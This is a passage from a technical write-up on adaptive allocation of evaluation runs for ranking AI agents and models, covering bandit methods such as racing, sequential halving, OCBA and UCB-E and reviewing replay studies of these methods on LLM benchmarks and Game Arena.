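Favouring tasks with a 50% pass rate across agents only superficially resembles Neyman allocation, which gives more runs to scenarios where one configuration's results vary from run to run. A task with a 50% pass rate may have no such variation, because half the agents may always pass it and the other half always fail. The task is useful because it separates the agents, whereas tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails don't help rank them.

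Rankings from the reduced benchmarks stayed close to the full rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Predictions of the full score were less reliable, especially for agents with new scaffolds, and Ndzomga advises benchmark operators who use the reduced set to report ranks instead of raw scores.

Scoring agents on only some of the tasks changes what the score means. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy, 40 middling and 20 hard tasks. Two agents both pass 95% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, but one passes 60% of the middling tasks and the other 50%. Their full scores are 64% and 60%. On the middling tasks alone they score 60% and 50%, so the order stays the same but the gap grows from 4 points to 10.

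High rank correlations are also easier to achieve when the agents differ widely in ability, and they are little help in judging close contenders. On Terminal-Bench, which had the most agents, the middling tasks gave an average correlation of 0.980, the same as random subsets of equal size. The method also needs enough middling tasks. SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four among its 65 tasks, and the correlation there was 0.74.

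A reduced set can keep the original meaning of the score if it covers the whole range of difficulty. She and Lin sorted their 519 questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took one question from each. A set of 200 questions chosen this way estimated the full score with an average error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for a random selection. Choosing each question adaptively and using a statistical model to predict results on the unasked ones reduced the error to 1.0 point. The model was necessary because the raw pass rate on the most informative questions does not estimate the benchmark score. Meta still deployed the fixed set because it was simpler to operate.

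## Rules for concentrating runs on close configurations

An evaluator also has to decide how many runs each configuration gets. On the fixed benchmark of the invented example, A leads C by 28.3 points but B by only 3.3. By the same calculation, separating A from B takes 88 sweeps each, while separating A from C takes about one sweep each. The number of runs needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap. A's lead over C is 8.5 times its lead over B, and this difference alone means that separating A from B takes 72 times as many runs.

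Machine-learning researchers call this problem *best-arm identification*. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Here an arm is a configuration, and a pull is a run or a whole sweep. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos show in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* that the number of pulls needed to find the best arm is on the order of the sum of 1/gap² over the other arms, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the number of arms. For A, B and C the sum is 900 + 12 = 912, and B accounts for 99% of it.

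Zhou, Belardi and colleagues computed this sum for real comparisons in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024). It was 966 for 154 language models on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and rose to 4,462 when they left out GPT-4 Turbo, because the remaining leaders were closer together. It was 107,445 for 205 prompts given to one small model on a mathematics test.

Dropping clear losers helps more when there are more of them. Dropping C at the start would give A and B 1.5 times as many sweeps as an equal split, which would make the standard error of their difference only 18% smaller. If 18 of 20 configurations were clear losers, dropping them would give the other two ten times as many sweeps and make the standard error of their difference 68% smaller.

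### The aim determines the allocation

An evaluator who wants only the best configuration should give extra runs to the leader and its close rivals. One who wants the best two needs to separate second place from third, and the order of the top two doesn't matter. In the example, that evaluator can stop now, because three sweeps already separate both A and B from C. A full ranking requires separating every pair of neighbours, so two configurations tied for last place can need as many extra runs as two tied for first.

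To determine which configurations score above a threshold, each one needs runs in proportion to its run variance divided by its squared distance from the threshold, regardless of how the others score. For a threshold of 50%, B is the closest and would get 55% of the runs, A 27% and C 18%.

*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer et al., 2026) proves that equal numbers of runs are best if every place in the ranking matters equally. If the weight of a place is 1/rank², runs should be proportional to 1/rank, which would give A 55% of the runs, B 27% and C 18%. The proof assumes that the models are equally noisy, and the rule ignores the gaps between scores. With 30 sweeps in total, the standard error of the difference between A and B would be 3.4 points under this rule, barely below the 3.5 points from an equal split.

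Some aims, such as naming the top three agents in the right order, require both identifying the best agents and ordering them. For such aims, *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted average of two errors: the share of the true top k missing from the estimated top k, and the share of pairs among the true top k that are in the wrong order. With m agents, the first error has weight (m − k)/(m − 1) and the second has weight (k − 1)/(m − 1), so only identification counts when k = 1 and only order counts when k = m.

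### A fixed budget or a fixed error rate

With a *fixed budget*, the evaluator spends a set number of runs and then picks the configuration with the highest score. The probability of a wrong choice depends on the gaps between the configurations' true scores, which the evaluator doesn't know. With a *fixed error rate*, usually called fixed confidence, the evaluator chooses an acceptable probability of error, such as 5%, and adds runs until the data support a choice at that error rate. The number of runs needed depends on the gaps, and if two configurations are exactly tied, the evaluation may never end.

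Picking a leader takes fewer runs than demonstrating a significant difference. If A's true lead over B is 3.3 points, 31 sweeps of each give a 95% probability that A finishes ahead. The 88-sweep calculation is stricter because it also requires A's measured lead to be statistically significant.

A fixed budget has a disadvantage when the difficulty of the problem is unknown. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) proves that, for K arms, every fixed-budget method has an error probability of at least about exp(−T/(H × log K)) on some problem, where T is the number of pulls and H measures difficulty by the inverse squares of the gaps. Researchers had expected some method to achieve about exp(−T/H) on every problem. With 20 configurations, log K is about 3, so not knowing the gaps can mean needing a budget several times larger. Methods that fix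 the error rate instead of the budget don't have this disadvantage.

### Racing

Racing methods run all configurations side by side and drop those that fall clearly behind. Maron and Moore, in *Hoeffding Races*, used one to choose among prediction models:

1. Pick a test point at random and evaluate every surviving model on it.
2. Update each model's average error and put an interval around it.
3. Drop every model whose best plausible error is worse than the worst plausible error of the leading model.
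4. Stop when one model remains, the test points run out or the intervals are narrow enough.

The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent results between 0 and 1. After n results, the half-width is

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the probability that this interval misses the true value. Since a mistake at any check could eliminate the best model, Maron and Moore divide the overall error allowance by the number of models times the number of checks.

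Racing was tested on six problems, each with 95 or 189 models. On a robot-control problem, it needed 83% fewer evaluations than testing every model on every point, and left six models in contention. On a problem about pool shots, it needed only 10% fewer and left 75 of 95 models, because most were about equally good. The model that did best in the full evaluation was always among those left.

Hoeffding's inequality makes racing slow on the example. Suppose a team plans up to 30 sweeps of each configuration, checks after every sweep and accepts a 5% error probability. If the scores stay the same, the intervals for A and C separate only after 11 sweeps, because the inequality allows for the largest possible run variance. With normal intervals based on the estimated variances, the team would drop C after the three existing sweeps, even after dividing the 5% among 30 checks of three pairs.

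Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need to set a maximum number of checks. In their *successive elimination*, every survivor gets one pull per round. After round t, the method drops each arm whose average is at least 2αₜ below the leader's, where

αₜ = √(ln(cKt²/δ)/t).

Here K is the number of arms, δ is the overall error allowance, and c is a constant above 4. The factor t² makes the error allowance smaller for later checks, so the error probabilities add up to less than δ even over infinitely many checks.

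Both methods can take a very long time when the last two configurations are nearly tied. Even-Dar and colleagues suggest also stopping once each of the k remaining configurations has had a number of runs proportional to (1/ε²) × ln(k/δ), and choosing the current leader. With probability at least 1 − δ, that leader's true score is within ε of the best.

### Successive rejects and sequential halving

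Under a fixed budget, an evaluator can schedule the eliminations in advance. Audibert and colleagues proposed *successive rejects*, which has K − 1 phases. In each phase, all remaining arms get the same number of pulls, and the one with the lowest average then drops out. By the end of phase k, each remaining arm has had

(T − K) / [L × (K + 1 − k)]

pulls, rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. With three configurations and a budget of 30 sweeps, every configuration gets 7 sweeps, the lowest drops out, and the other two get 4 more.

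*Sequential halving* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013, *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*) removes configurations faster. It divides the budget equally among log₂ K rounds (rounded up), splits each round's share equally among the surviving configurations and keeps the better half. With 20 configurations and 200 sweeps, it runs five rounds of about 40 sweeps each, which leave 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1 survivors.

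The table shows how many sweeps each of the last two configurations gets:

| Method | 3 configurations, 30 sweeps | 20 configurations, 200 sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 10 | 10 |
| Successive rejects | 11 | 30 |
| Sequential halving | 12 | 47 |
| Dropping all but two after three sweeps | 13.5 | 73 |
| Dropping all but two at the start | 15 | 100 |

A team could reach the limit in the last row only if it already knew which configurations would lose. For a team comparing three configurations, the choice of method hardly matters.

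Both methods always finish within budget and need no estimate of the gaps, but they can't reverse an elimination. With 20 configurations, sequential halving removes ten after two sweeps. At that point, the estimated difference between two configurations as noisy as A and B has a standard error of 7.9 points. This is harmless if most configurations are 30 points behind, but if a dozen are within a few points of the best, the first round could easily eliminate the best one.

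The published guarantees are too cautious for planning. Audibert and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error probability of successive rejects. For A, B and C, this bound falls below 5% only after about 9,800 runs, or 490 sweeps in total. Under the normal approximation, 31 sweeps each of A and B, plus a few of C, are enough. The bound is looser because it allows for the largest possible run variance and adds up worst cases.

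With hundreds of candidate prompts, the budget may not cover even one sweep of each. *Box Thirding* (2026) points out that good candidates can then lose because they are never tested, and that the main difficulty is screening enough candidates. In this case, an evaluator can test each prompt on a few scenarios first, or start with a random selection of prompts.

### Optimal computing budget allocation

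Elimination methods run all survivors equally often, however far apart they are. *Optimal computing budget allocation* (OCBA), which Chen, Lin and Yücesan (2000) introduced in *Simulation Budget Allocation for Further Enhancing the Efficiency of Ordinal Optimization*, instead gives each configuration a share based on its gap and its noise:

- For every configuration i except the leader, the number of sweeps Nᵢ is proportional to σᵢ²/gapᵢ², where gapᵢ is its distance from the leader.
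- For the leader, N = σ × √(Σ Nᵢ²/σᵢ²), where σ is the leader's own standard deviation and the sum covers all the others.

The first rule makes every rival about equally unlikely to overtake the leader by luck. The leader needs more sweeps because it takes part in every comparison. With 19 rivals that are equally noisy and equally far behind, the leader gets √19 (about 4.4) times as many sweeps as each rival.

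The true gaps and variances are unknown, so the method estimates them as it goes. Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms*, describe the steps:

1. Run a pilot with the same number of sweeps for every configuration.
2. Increase the planned total by a fixed amount and calculate each configuration's target from the current averages and variances.
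3. Run every configuration that is below its target until it reaches it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget is gone, then choose the configuration with the highest average.

The first rule gives 0.133/0.0333² = 120 for B and 0.100/0.283² = 1.25 for C, so B should get about 96 times as many sweeps as C. The second rule gives 112 for A, or 0.94 times B's number. A therefore gets 48% of the sweeps, B gets 51% and C gets 0.5%.

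With a total of 30 sweeps, C's target is 0.2, and it has already had three. The other 27 are split between A, with 13, and B, with 14. The standard error of their difference is then 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 under an equal three-way split. If the true gap is the observed 3.3 points, the probability that A finishes ahead rises from 83% to 86%.

The 96-to-1 ratio is imprecise because the formula treats the 3.3-point gap as exact, although the gap's standard error is 6.5 points. If B were really 10 points behind A, the ratio would be 11 to 1. The formula also divides by zero when a rival's estimated gap is zero, and it gives no further runs to a rival whose estimated variance is zero. A shared prior like the one for noisy scenarios avoids the zero-variance problem.

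### When a bad start is never corrected

Using early estimates in an allocation formula can leave a good configuration with too few runs. Suppose a fourth configuration, D, is the best, with a true score of 65% and the same run noise as A. By chance, it passes only 33 of 60 runs (55%) in its first three sweeps, which happens 1% to 2% of the time.

D now appears to be 8.3 points behind A, so OCBA assigns it 7% of the total budget of 40 sweeps. Its target is 2.7 sweeps, fewer than the three it has already had. As long as A and B keep their averages, D gets no more sweeps, and its score stays at 55%. Audibert and colleagues describe the same failure in a method that estimates the difficulty of the problem along the way. An arm with abnormally low early results stops getting pulls, so its average never recovers.

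A minimum allocation guards against this. Suppose every configuration must get at least five sweeps, half of an equal share. D's two extra sweeps would on average raise its score to 59% and reduce its apparent gap to 4.3 points. OCBA would then assign D 20% of the budget, or eight sweeps. The minimum would waste only the two extra sweeps given to C, which really is worse.

The minimum should grow with the budget. A common suggestion for OCBA is a pilot of 5 to 20 samples per option, whatever the total. Wu and Zhou prove that with a fixed pilot of N₀ samples, the probability of a wrong choice falls no faster than in proportion to

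1/T^((K − 1)(N₀ − 1)).

With three configurations and a fixed pilot of three sweeps, the error probability falls as 1/T⁴, where T is the total budget. If the pilot instead grows in proportion to the total budget, the error probability falls exponentially. The proofs assume independent, normally distributed samples, but a fixed pilot is also risky for pass/fail results, because a larger total budget doesn't reduce the chance of misleading pilot results.

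Random selection offers similar protection. Zouhar and colleagues prove that the estimated ranking converges to the true one if, at every step, each model has at least some fixed probability of running next.

### Confidence bounds and top-two sampling

Instead of calculating targets, an evaluator can choose each sweep according to which configurations could still be the best. Audibert and colleagues' *UCB-E* (for "upper confidence bound exploration") always runs the configuration with the highest value of

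average score + √(a/n),

where n is the number of sweeps it has had. A configuration gets its turn if it scores well or if it has had few sweeps. When the budget is gone, the one with the highest average wins.

The constant a controls how much the method explores. Its recommended value is proportional to the budget divided by the sum of the inverse squared gaps, but the evaluator doesn't know the gaps. If a is too small, a configuration with unlucky early runs can permanently stop receiving runs. If a is very large, the method splits the runs equally.

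UCB-E also tends to run the leader more often than its closest rival, although comparing two equally noisy configurations is most efficient with equal numbers of runs. *LUCB*, which Jamieson and Nowak describe in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, corrects this by running two configurations at each step:

1. Find the leader, which is the configuration with the highest average.
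2. Among the others, find the challenger, which has the highest upper confidence bound.
3. Run both once and update their intervals.
4. Stop when the leader's lower bound is above the challenger's upper bound.

Jamieson and Nowak compared the methods on six simulated arms with evenly spaced averages. The elimination method behaved like an equal split at first and removed the arms one at a time, while UCB and LUCB concentrated on the best arm early. They also tested a more complicated elimination method with the best theoretical guarantee. It barely improved on an equal split with the same stopping rule, because the theory ignores constant factors, which were very large for this method.

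*Top-two sampling* makes the same kind of choice with Bayesian probabilities. The program draws a score for each configuration from its posterior. With probability β, often one half, it runs the configuration with the highest draw. Otherwise it redraws the scores until a different configuration comes first, and runs that one. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) notes that for the fastest convergence, β has to equal the best configuration's ideal share of the runs, but this share is unknown. In the example, C would almost never come first in a draw, so A and B would each get about half of the new sweeps.

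OCBA, LUCB and top-two sampling therefore all roughly alternate between A and B here. They differ more when several configurations are close to the leader. All three spend most of the budget on a near tie, even if nobody cares which of the two configurations is better.

### Deciding in advance which gaps matter

In 1954, the statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed a remedy called the *indifference zone*. Before the experiment, the evaluator sets the smallest gap worth resolving. The procedure then guarantees a chosen probability, say 95%, of selecting the best configuration if its lead over the runner-up is at least that large. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller leads, which the evaluator has decided don't matter.

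The zone determines the maximum cost. For A and B alone, a 95% probability of choosing correctly requires

R = 1.645² × 0.0125/gap²

sweeps of each, where 0.0125 is the sum of their one-sweep variances. A zone of 10 points requires 4 sweeps, 5 points requires 14, and 1 point requires 339. With three configurations, the winner has to beat two rivals. Allowing each comparison half of the 5% error replaces 1.645 with 1.96, so a 5-point zone requires 20 sweeps.

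Suppose the team runs 20 sweeps each of A and B, and the gap stays at 3.3 points. The 95% interval for the difference is now −1.6 to 8.2 points, so the order is unresolved and the team reports a tie. The gap could still exceed 5 points, because the interval extends to 8.2. But the team can safely choose A, which is unlikely to be more than 1.6 points worse than B. Showing that two configurations are equivalent would require the whole interval to lie between −5 and 5, which can take many more runs.

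The team has to set the zone before seeing the scores. Otherwise, once it sees A leading by 3.3 points, it may be tempted to choose a 3-point zone if it favours A or a 5-point zone if it favours B.

### Shared scenarios, batches and unequal costs

All these methods compare averages, so the averages have to cover the same scenarios. The simplest way to ensure this is to allocate whole sweeps. If a sweep is too expensive, all configurations can run the scenarios in the same random order, as in the method of Zouhar and colleagues, where each selected model gets the next item on a common list. A model that has only reached item 10 should then be compared with the others on those ten items. Otherwise, if the list starts with the hardest scenarios, every model that stopped early would have an unfairly low average.

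For the new-scenario score, with one run per scenario, testing A and B on the same scenarios also gives the same precision as testing them on separate ones, with 40% fewer scenarios per configuration. The variance of the difference between A and B is 0.294 per scenario when they share scenarios and 0.489 when they don't. The usual OCBA formula assumes independent samples, so it doesn't account for this reduction.

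Agent runs can take hours, so evaluators usually launch many at once, and a method that waits for each result would be too slow. *PAC Best Arm Identification Under a Deadline* (Thananjeyan, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where the evaluator has a limited number of rounds but can do as many runs as needed in each. Sequential halving suits such limits because, with 20 configurations, a team that can launch a whole round at once waits for results only five times.

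If the team can run only a fixed number of sweeps at once, a batch may contain the end of one round and the start of the next. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii, 2024) gives a method that finishes all of one configuration's sweeps for the round before starting the next configuration's. When a batch spans two rounds, the method can then promote configurations that have already finished. They prove that, for K configurations, the final choice is the same as without batches if there are at least 4 × ⌈log₂ K⌉ batches and enough sweeps to try every configuration in the first round. For 20 configurations and 200 sweeps, 20 batches of ten meet this condition.

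The σ/√cost rule for scenarios also applies to sweeps when configurations differ in cost. If a sweep of A costs four times as much as a sweep of B, B should get 2.1 times as many sweeps. This gives the same precision as equal numbers of sweeps for 12% less money. If A costs 100 times as much, B should get 11 times as many sweeps, which saves 43%.

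## How adaptive allocation has performed in model evaluation

Most tests of these rules on language models use stored results. Researchers take a complete table of results, with a row for each configuration and a column for each test item, and hide it from the allocation rule. Each time the rule picks a configuration, the program reveals one more result from that row. At the end, the researchers check whether the rule's choice matches the winner in the full table. They repeat this *replay* many times, shuffling the items each time.

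Almost all of these tables contain a single result per configuration and item, so the rule determines which configuration gets a new item, not whether to repeat an old one. A benchmark with 20 scenarios is different because new items soon run out, leaving only repeats to allocate.

### Finding the best configuration from part of the table

Much of this work builds on a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues, which adapted UCB-E to language models. They tested it on six tables of recorded results, each covering 103 to 205 configurations (models or prompts) and 784 to 1,546 questions. On some tables, dividing evaluations equally among configurations reliably identified the best one only after covering at least 90% of all configuration-question pairs. UCB-E and a variant that predicts missing results found it with 5% to 15% of the usual resources.

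The variant, UCB-E-LRF, uses *low-rank factorization* to predict missing scores. In the simplest case, every score in the table is the product of one number for the configuration and one for the question. One complete row and one complete column then determine the rest of the table, so a table of 200 configurations and 1,000 questions would require 1,199 results instead of 200,000. Real tables follow this pattern only roughly, so the program models each score as a sum of several such products and fits them to the results it has. It repeats the fit with different results left out, and treats a prediction as uncertain if the fits disagree. It then picks the configuration with the highest score after adding an allowance for uncertainty, and tests it on the question with the least certain prediction. The variant worked best when the leading configurations were close, and plain UCB-E when they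 were far apart.

The evidence for UCB-E comes from these replays, because its theoretical guarantee is too weak to help. With m configurations, T evaluations and H as the sum of the inverse squared gaps, the probability of a correct choice is at least

1 − 2Tm × exp(−(T − m)/(18H)).

For all six tables this lower bound is negative, even with a budget that covers every pair.

Predicted results can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a model has answered 40 of 100 questions and passed 24. The program predicts 42 passes on the other 60, but the model would pass only 30. Counting the predictions as results gives a score of 66%, when the true score is 54%.

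Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, remove this bias with a method called PULSE. When a model answers a new question, drawn at random from the u questions it has not yet answered, PULSE estimates its score as

(1/n) × [observed passes + λ × predicted passes + u × (s − λŝ)].

Here n is the number of questions in the benchmark, s is the new result and ŝ is the prediction for it. In the example, s averages 0.5 and ŝ averages 0.7 over the 60 remaining questions. With λ = 1, the last term averages −12, so the estimate averages 54%, as it should. A single estimate is very noisy because it uses one question to represent 60, so PULSE averages the estimates from all of the model's turns. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and is meant to shrink when the predictions are poor. With the ideal weight, the variance is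 at most 1 − ρ² times that of a plain average, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and results. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the variance by at least 25%, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by at least 64%.

Tolochinsky and colleagues replayed the results of 4,400 models on 21,500 questions. They used the older half of the models to learn how the questions relate to each other, and the newer half as candidates. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer evaluations than UCB-E to reach a 95% chance of finding the best of 1,000 candidates. A version that used the predictions without the correction did worse at every budget than ignoring the predictions. That version estimates scores in the same way as UCB-E-LRF but picks questions at random, so it is not a direct test of UCB-E-LRF. A team with its own small test suite could hardly copy PULSE, because it has no archive of thousands of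 older models' results on its scenarios.

### Pricing each evaluation

UCB-E and PULSE treat all evaluations as equally expensive and require the evaluator to choose the budget in advance. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) addresses both problems. A configuration's *Gittins index* is the guaranteed score an alternative would need to offer before further tests of the configuration stopped being worth their cost.

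Suppose a configuration has an estimated score of 60% and one batch of tests left. The batch will shift the estimate with a standard deviation of 5 points, and it costs as much as one point of score is worth to the team. The index is then 62.5%. It rises to 64.5% if the batch costs half as much, or to 69% if the cost stays the same but the standard deviation is 10 points. When more batches remain, the program works backwards from the last one and stores the answers in a table, so each decision takes almost no time.

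The method, GittinsEval, always tests the configuration with the highest index. It stops when that configuration has already answered every question. Unlike optstop, which waits for a narrow interval, it stops when the likely gain from more tests no longer justifies running them. An evaluator who has to stop sooner can subtract one standard deviation from each configuration's estimated score and choose the highest result, which guards against a few lucky early results.

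Xie and colleagues tested GittinsEval by replaying three of the tables used for UCB-E, or close variants of them, and 57 subjects from MMLU. Each subject had 1,500 configurations, which combined 15 models with 100 prompt templates. They measured how far the recommended configuration's stored score fell below the best stored score. The shortfall was often close to zero after 1% to 2% of a full evaluation, and the stopping rule usually took effect at 1% to 10%. GittinsEval generally matched or beat UCB-E at low budgets, with a larger advantage on MMLU. General-purpose Bayesian optimization methods sometimes did better on MMLU subjects with few questions.

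These results make the method look somewhat better than it is. The stronger of the two versions took its prior from average scores in the same tables it was tested on, and tests on these benchmarks also guided the choice of the constant that converts dollars into points. Picking a candidate that scores close to the best is also easier than picking the best one, because many of the 1,500 similar candidates are probably almost as good. The method also assumes one price per model, but the cost of an agent run depends heavily on the task.

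### Concentrating on the top of a ranking

Zouhar and colleagues wanted to rank the leading models correctly, not only identify the winner. They replayed 37 campaigns from WMT, an annual machine translation competition in which human raters score the translations. Each campaign covered one language pair in one year from 2023 to 2025. The campaigns contained 290,000 ratings in total and averaged 15 models and 570 items each. Every model started with five items, and each further rating went to a new item.

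They tested the rule that selects models in proportion to 1/rank, and a second rule called *confusion minimization*, which also takes the gaps and the noise into account:

1. For each pair of models a and b, estimate the probability that their current order is right: P(a, b) = Φ(|meanₐ − mean_b| / √(sₐ²/nₐ + s_b²/n_b)). Here s² is the variance of a model's scores, n is its number of scores, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.
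2. Calculate P⁺(a, b), which is the same probability with one more score for model a and unchanged averages.
3. Select the model a with the largest value of wₐ × Σ w_b × [P⁺(a, b) − P(a, b)], where the sum covers all other models and the weight w is 1/rank².

In the invented example, with a sweep as the unit, the formula gives a 69.7% probability that A and B are in the right order. A fourth sweep of A would raise it to 70.9%, and a fourth sweep of B, whose scores are slightly noisier, would raise it to 71.0%, so the next sweep goes to B. The gain from another sweep of C would be thousands of times smaller, because C's place is already almost certain.

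The rule fails when two configurations are tied. Because it assumes the averages will not change, the probability for a tied pair stays at 50% no matter how many sweeps the pair gets. If A and B had the same score and the variances stayed as they are, the rule would give the next sweep to C. Exact ties are common with pass/fail results on 20 scenarios, so an evaluator should combine this rule with a minimum number of sweeps for every close configuration.

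To measure success, Zouhar and colleagues compared each ranking with the one from all the ratings. Their measure is the weighted share of pairs in the right order minus the weighted share in the wrong order, where a pair's weight is the product of the two models' weights. First and second place have a weight of 1/4, while ninth and tenth have 1/8,100. The table gives the averages over all budgets:

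| Rule | Random item order | Easy items first | Easy items first, corrected for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| In proportion to 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
| Confusion minimization | 0.950 | 0.803 | not reported |
| Successive rejects | 0.949 | 0.749 | 0.912 |

With items in random order, adaptive allocation reduced the weighted share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.8% to about 2.5%. A rule that could see the whole table and always took the best next step also averaged a weighted agreement of 0.951, so there was little left to gain. The ranking became more accurate at the top but less accurate elsewhere. When every pair counted equally, agreement fell from 0.892 with equal allocation to 0.885 with the 1/rank rule and 0.881 with confusion minimization.

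Presenting easy items first harmed the adaptive rules most, because the leading models get more items and so reach the harder ones. The remedy is to estimate a quality for each model and a difficulty for each item, then predict the missing scores by assuming that each score is roughly the sum of the two. Every model's average then covers the same items.

WMT adopted dynamic allocation for its human evaluation in 2026, so at least one of these methods has moved beyond tests on stored ratings. In live use, raters may become stricter as weak models drop out and they see mostly good translations, a risk that stored ratings cannot show.

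### Agents with noisy scores

Lanctot and colleagues studied agents whose scores vary between attempts, so their methods can run the same agent on the same task repeatedly. In each round, a method picks a task and two agents, draws one random score for each agent and updates its ranking. Their simulations had eight agents and 50 tasks. The agents' ranking varied by task around a single true ranking. Scores ranged from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20.

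The simplest baseline, which picks tasks and agents at random and ranks the agents by average score, was hard to beat. When agents ranked similarly across tasks, it put an average of 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order over 10,000 rounds, the lowest of any method, compared with 0.6% for the chess rating system Elo. Several methods identified and ordered the top three without error within 2,000 rounds, or about ten runs of each agent on each task. When rankings varied more across tasks, a method that concentrated on a representative subset of tasks had an error of 0.037 for the top three, compared with 0.049 for the baseline.

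The same baseline did worst in a test based on eight agents' published results in 57 Atari games. It put 26% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.1% for Elo and 0.8% for Soft Condorcet Optimization, which looks for the ranking that best agrees with all the individual comparisons. In this test, the correct ranking was defined as the one that agreed best with the agents' orders in the separate games. An average also depends on the size of the differences, so it estimates something else, which more runs would not fix. This problem does not arise for a pass/fail benchmark whose official score is an average.

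The study mostly compares ways of turning results into a ranking, and it offers little evidence for adaptive allocation. Of its 17 methods, 11 pick both tasks and agents uniformly at random. On the Atari data, the eight best methods for ranking the top three agents were all among these 11.

### Choosing a coding agent on a budget

Agents are expensive to test, and the cost varies widely from one agent to another. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) replayed records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. Their main table covers 34 entries and 48 software-repair tasks, with one attempt per entry on each task, and cost $5,400 to produce. They allocated dollars instead of evaluations, so in each round their version of sequential halving gives every surviving entry the same dollar budget.

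A choice counted as a success if the agent was within the user's spending limit and did not score significantly below the best agent within that limit. Halving reached an 80% success rate for $354, or 6.6% of the full cost, while running every entry on randomly chosen tasks took $756. Halving was the cheapest way to reach this rate on six of the seven benchmarks and tied for cheapest on the other. More complicated rules brought no consistent improvement.

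But the definition of success is generous. At the average price, $354 pays for about 107 runs, or three per entry, which is too few to learn much about the differences between good agents. The rule succeeds partly because 40% of the pairs do not differ significantly even with all 48 tasks. On SciCode, no pair differs significantly, so every affordable choice counted as a success. When Srinivasan and Menzies counted only the agent with the highest recorded score as a success, halving found it just 60.5% of the time on the software-repair tasks, even with 25% of the full budget. The agents it chose scored 1.4 points below the best on average.

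They also work out the smallest gap that one run per task can establish. If two agents get different results on k tasks and the same agent does better on all of them, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is below 0.05 only when k is at least 6. The smallest significant gap on their main table is therefore 6/48, or 12.5 points. For 20 scenarios it would be 30 points, which is more than A's lead over C.

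In practice, nobody knows what a run will cost until it ends. When the replay hid the costs as well, halving was cheapest on only four of the seven benchmarks. With a budget of 10% of the full cost, halving always overspent on the software-repair tasks, although by only $3 on average. Costs also depend on which tasks are chosen. The hardest software-repair tasks cost 1.7 times as much per attempt as those of medium difficulty, so an evaluator who tests only on medium tasks would underestimate the cost of using the agent by about 20%.

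### Scheduling matches between agents

The largest live test is Game Arena, where Google DeepMind and Kaggle have language models play each other at ten games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheduler that decides how often each pair of models plays each game. Here the evaluators do repeat the same contest, since two models can play each other dozens of times.

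The scheduler gives each model a strength θ, and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. It allows indirect evidence, because results against common opponents also show which of two models is stronger. From the estimated difference and its standard error, the scheduler calculates its confidence q that the two models are in the right order. The planned number of matches, T, then shrinks to

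T × (1 − x³), with x = 20 × (q − 0.95), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The target number of matches stays at the planned number up to a confidence of 95%. With 100 planned matches, the target falls to 78 at 98% confidence and 48 at 99%. If later results lower the confidence, the target rises again.

With 39 models, the scheduler used 147,015 matches instead of the 384,200 needed to play the full number for every pair, saving 61.7% of the matches and $2.4 million. It counted each match in the two team games four times, which overstated its savings there. In the other eight games, it saved 61.9% of the matches. Pairs more than 500 Elo points apart, where the stronger model should win about 95% of the time, played 15.5% of their planned matches, while pairs within 40 points played 95.6%.

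Plomecka and colleagues had the resources to check the resulting ranking against a complete tournament only for chess, using stored results from 18 models. The scheduler used 1,462 of the 6,120 games and put 1.1% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.1% for an equal split of the same number of games. It found the same top five as the full tournament in every replay, while the equal split did so in 54.5% of replays.

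The savings depend on the number of planned matches, which the organisers set for practical reasons rather than from a power calculation. The scheduler also doesn't reassign the matches it saves to close pairs, which play until they reach the limit. Some places in the ranking therefore remain undecided. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, in second and third place, are 5 Elo points apart with overlapping intervals, and many mid-table neighbours are equally hard to separate.

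### From new items to repeated runs

Only two of the seven studies repeat the same item:

| Study | Candidates | Items | Repeats? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 103 to 205 | 784 to 1,546 | No | Replay |
| Tolochinsky and colleagues | 1,000 or more | 9,500 or 12,000 | No | Replay |
| Xie and colleagues | 103 to 1,500 | 150 or fewer to 1,000 or more | No | Replay |
| Zouhar and colleagues | 15 on average | 570 on average | No | Replay, then live use |
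| Srinivasan and Menzies | 15 to 61 | 33 to 307 | No | Replay |
| Lanctot and colleagues | 8 | 50 or 57 | Yes | Simulated scores |
| Plomecka and colleagues | 39 | 10 games | Yes | Live, chess replay |

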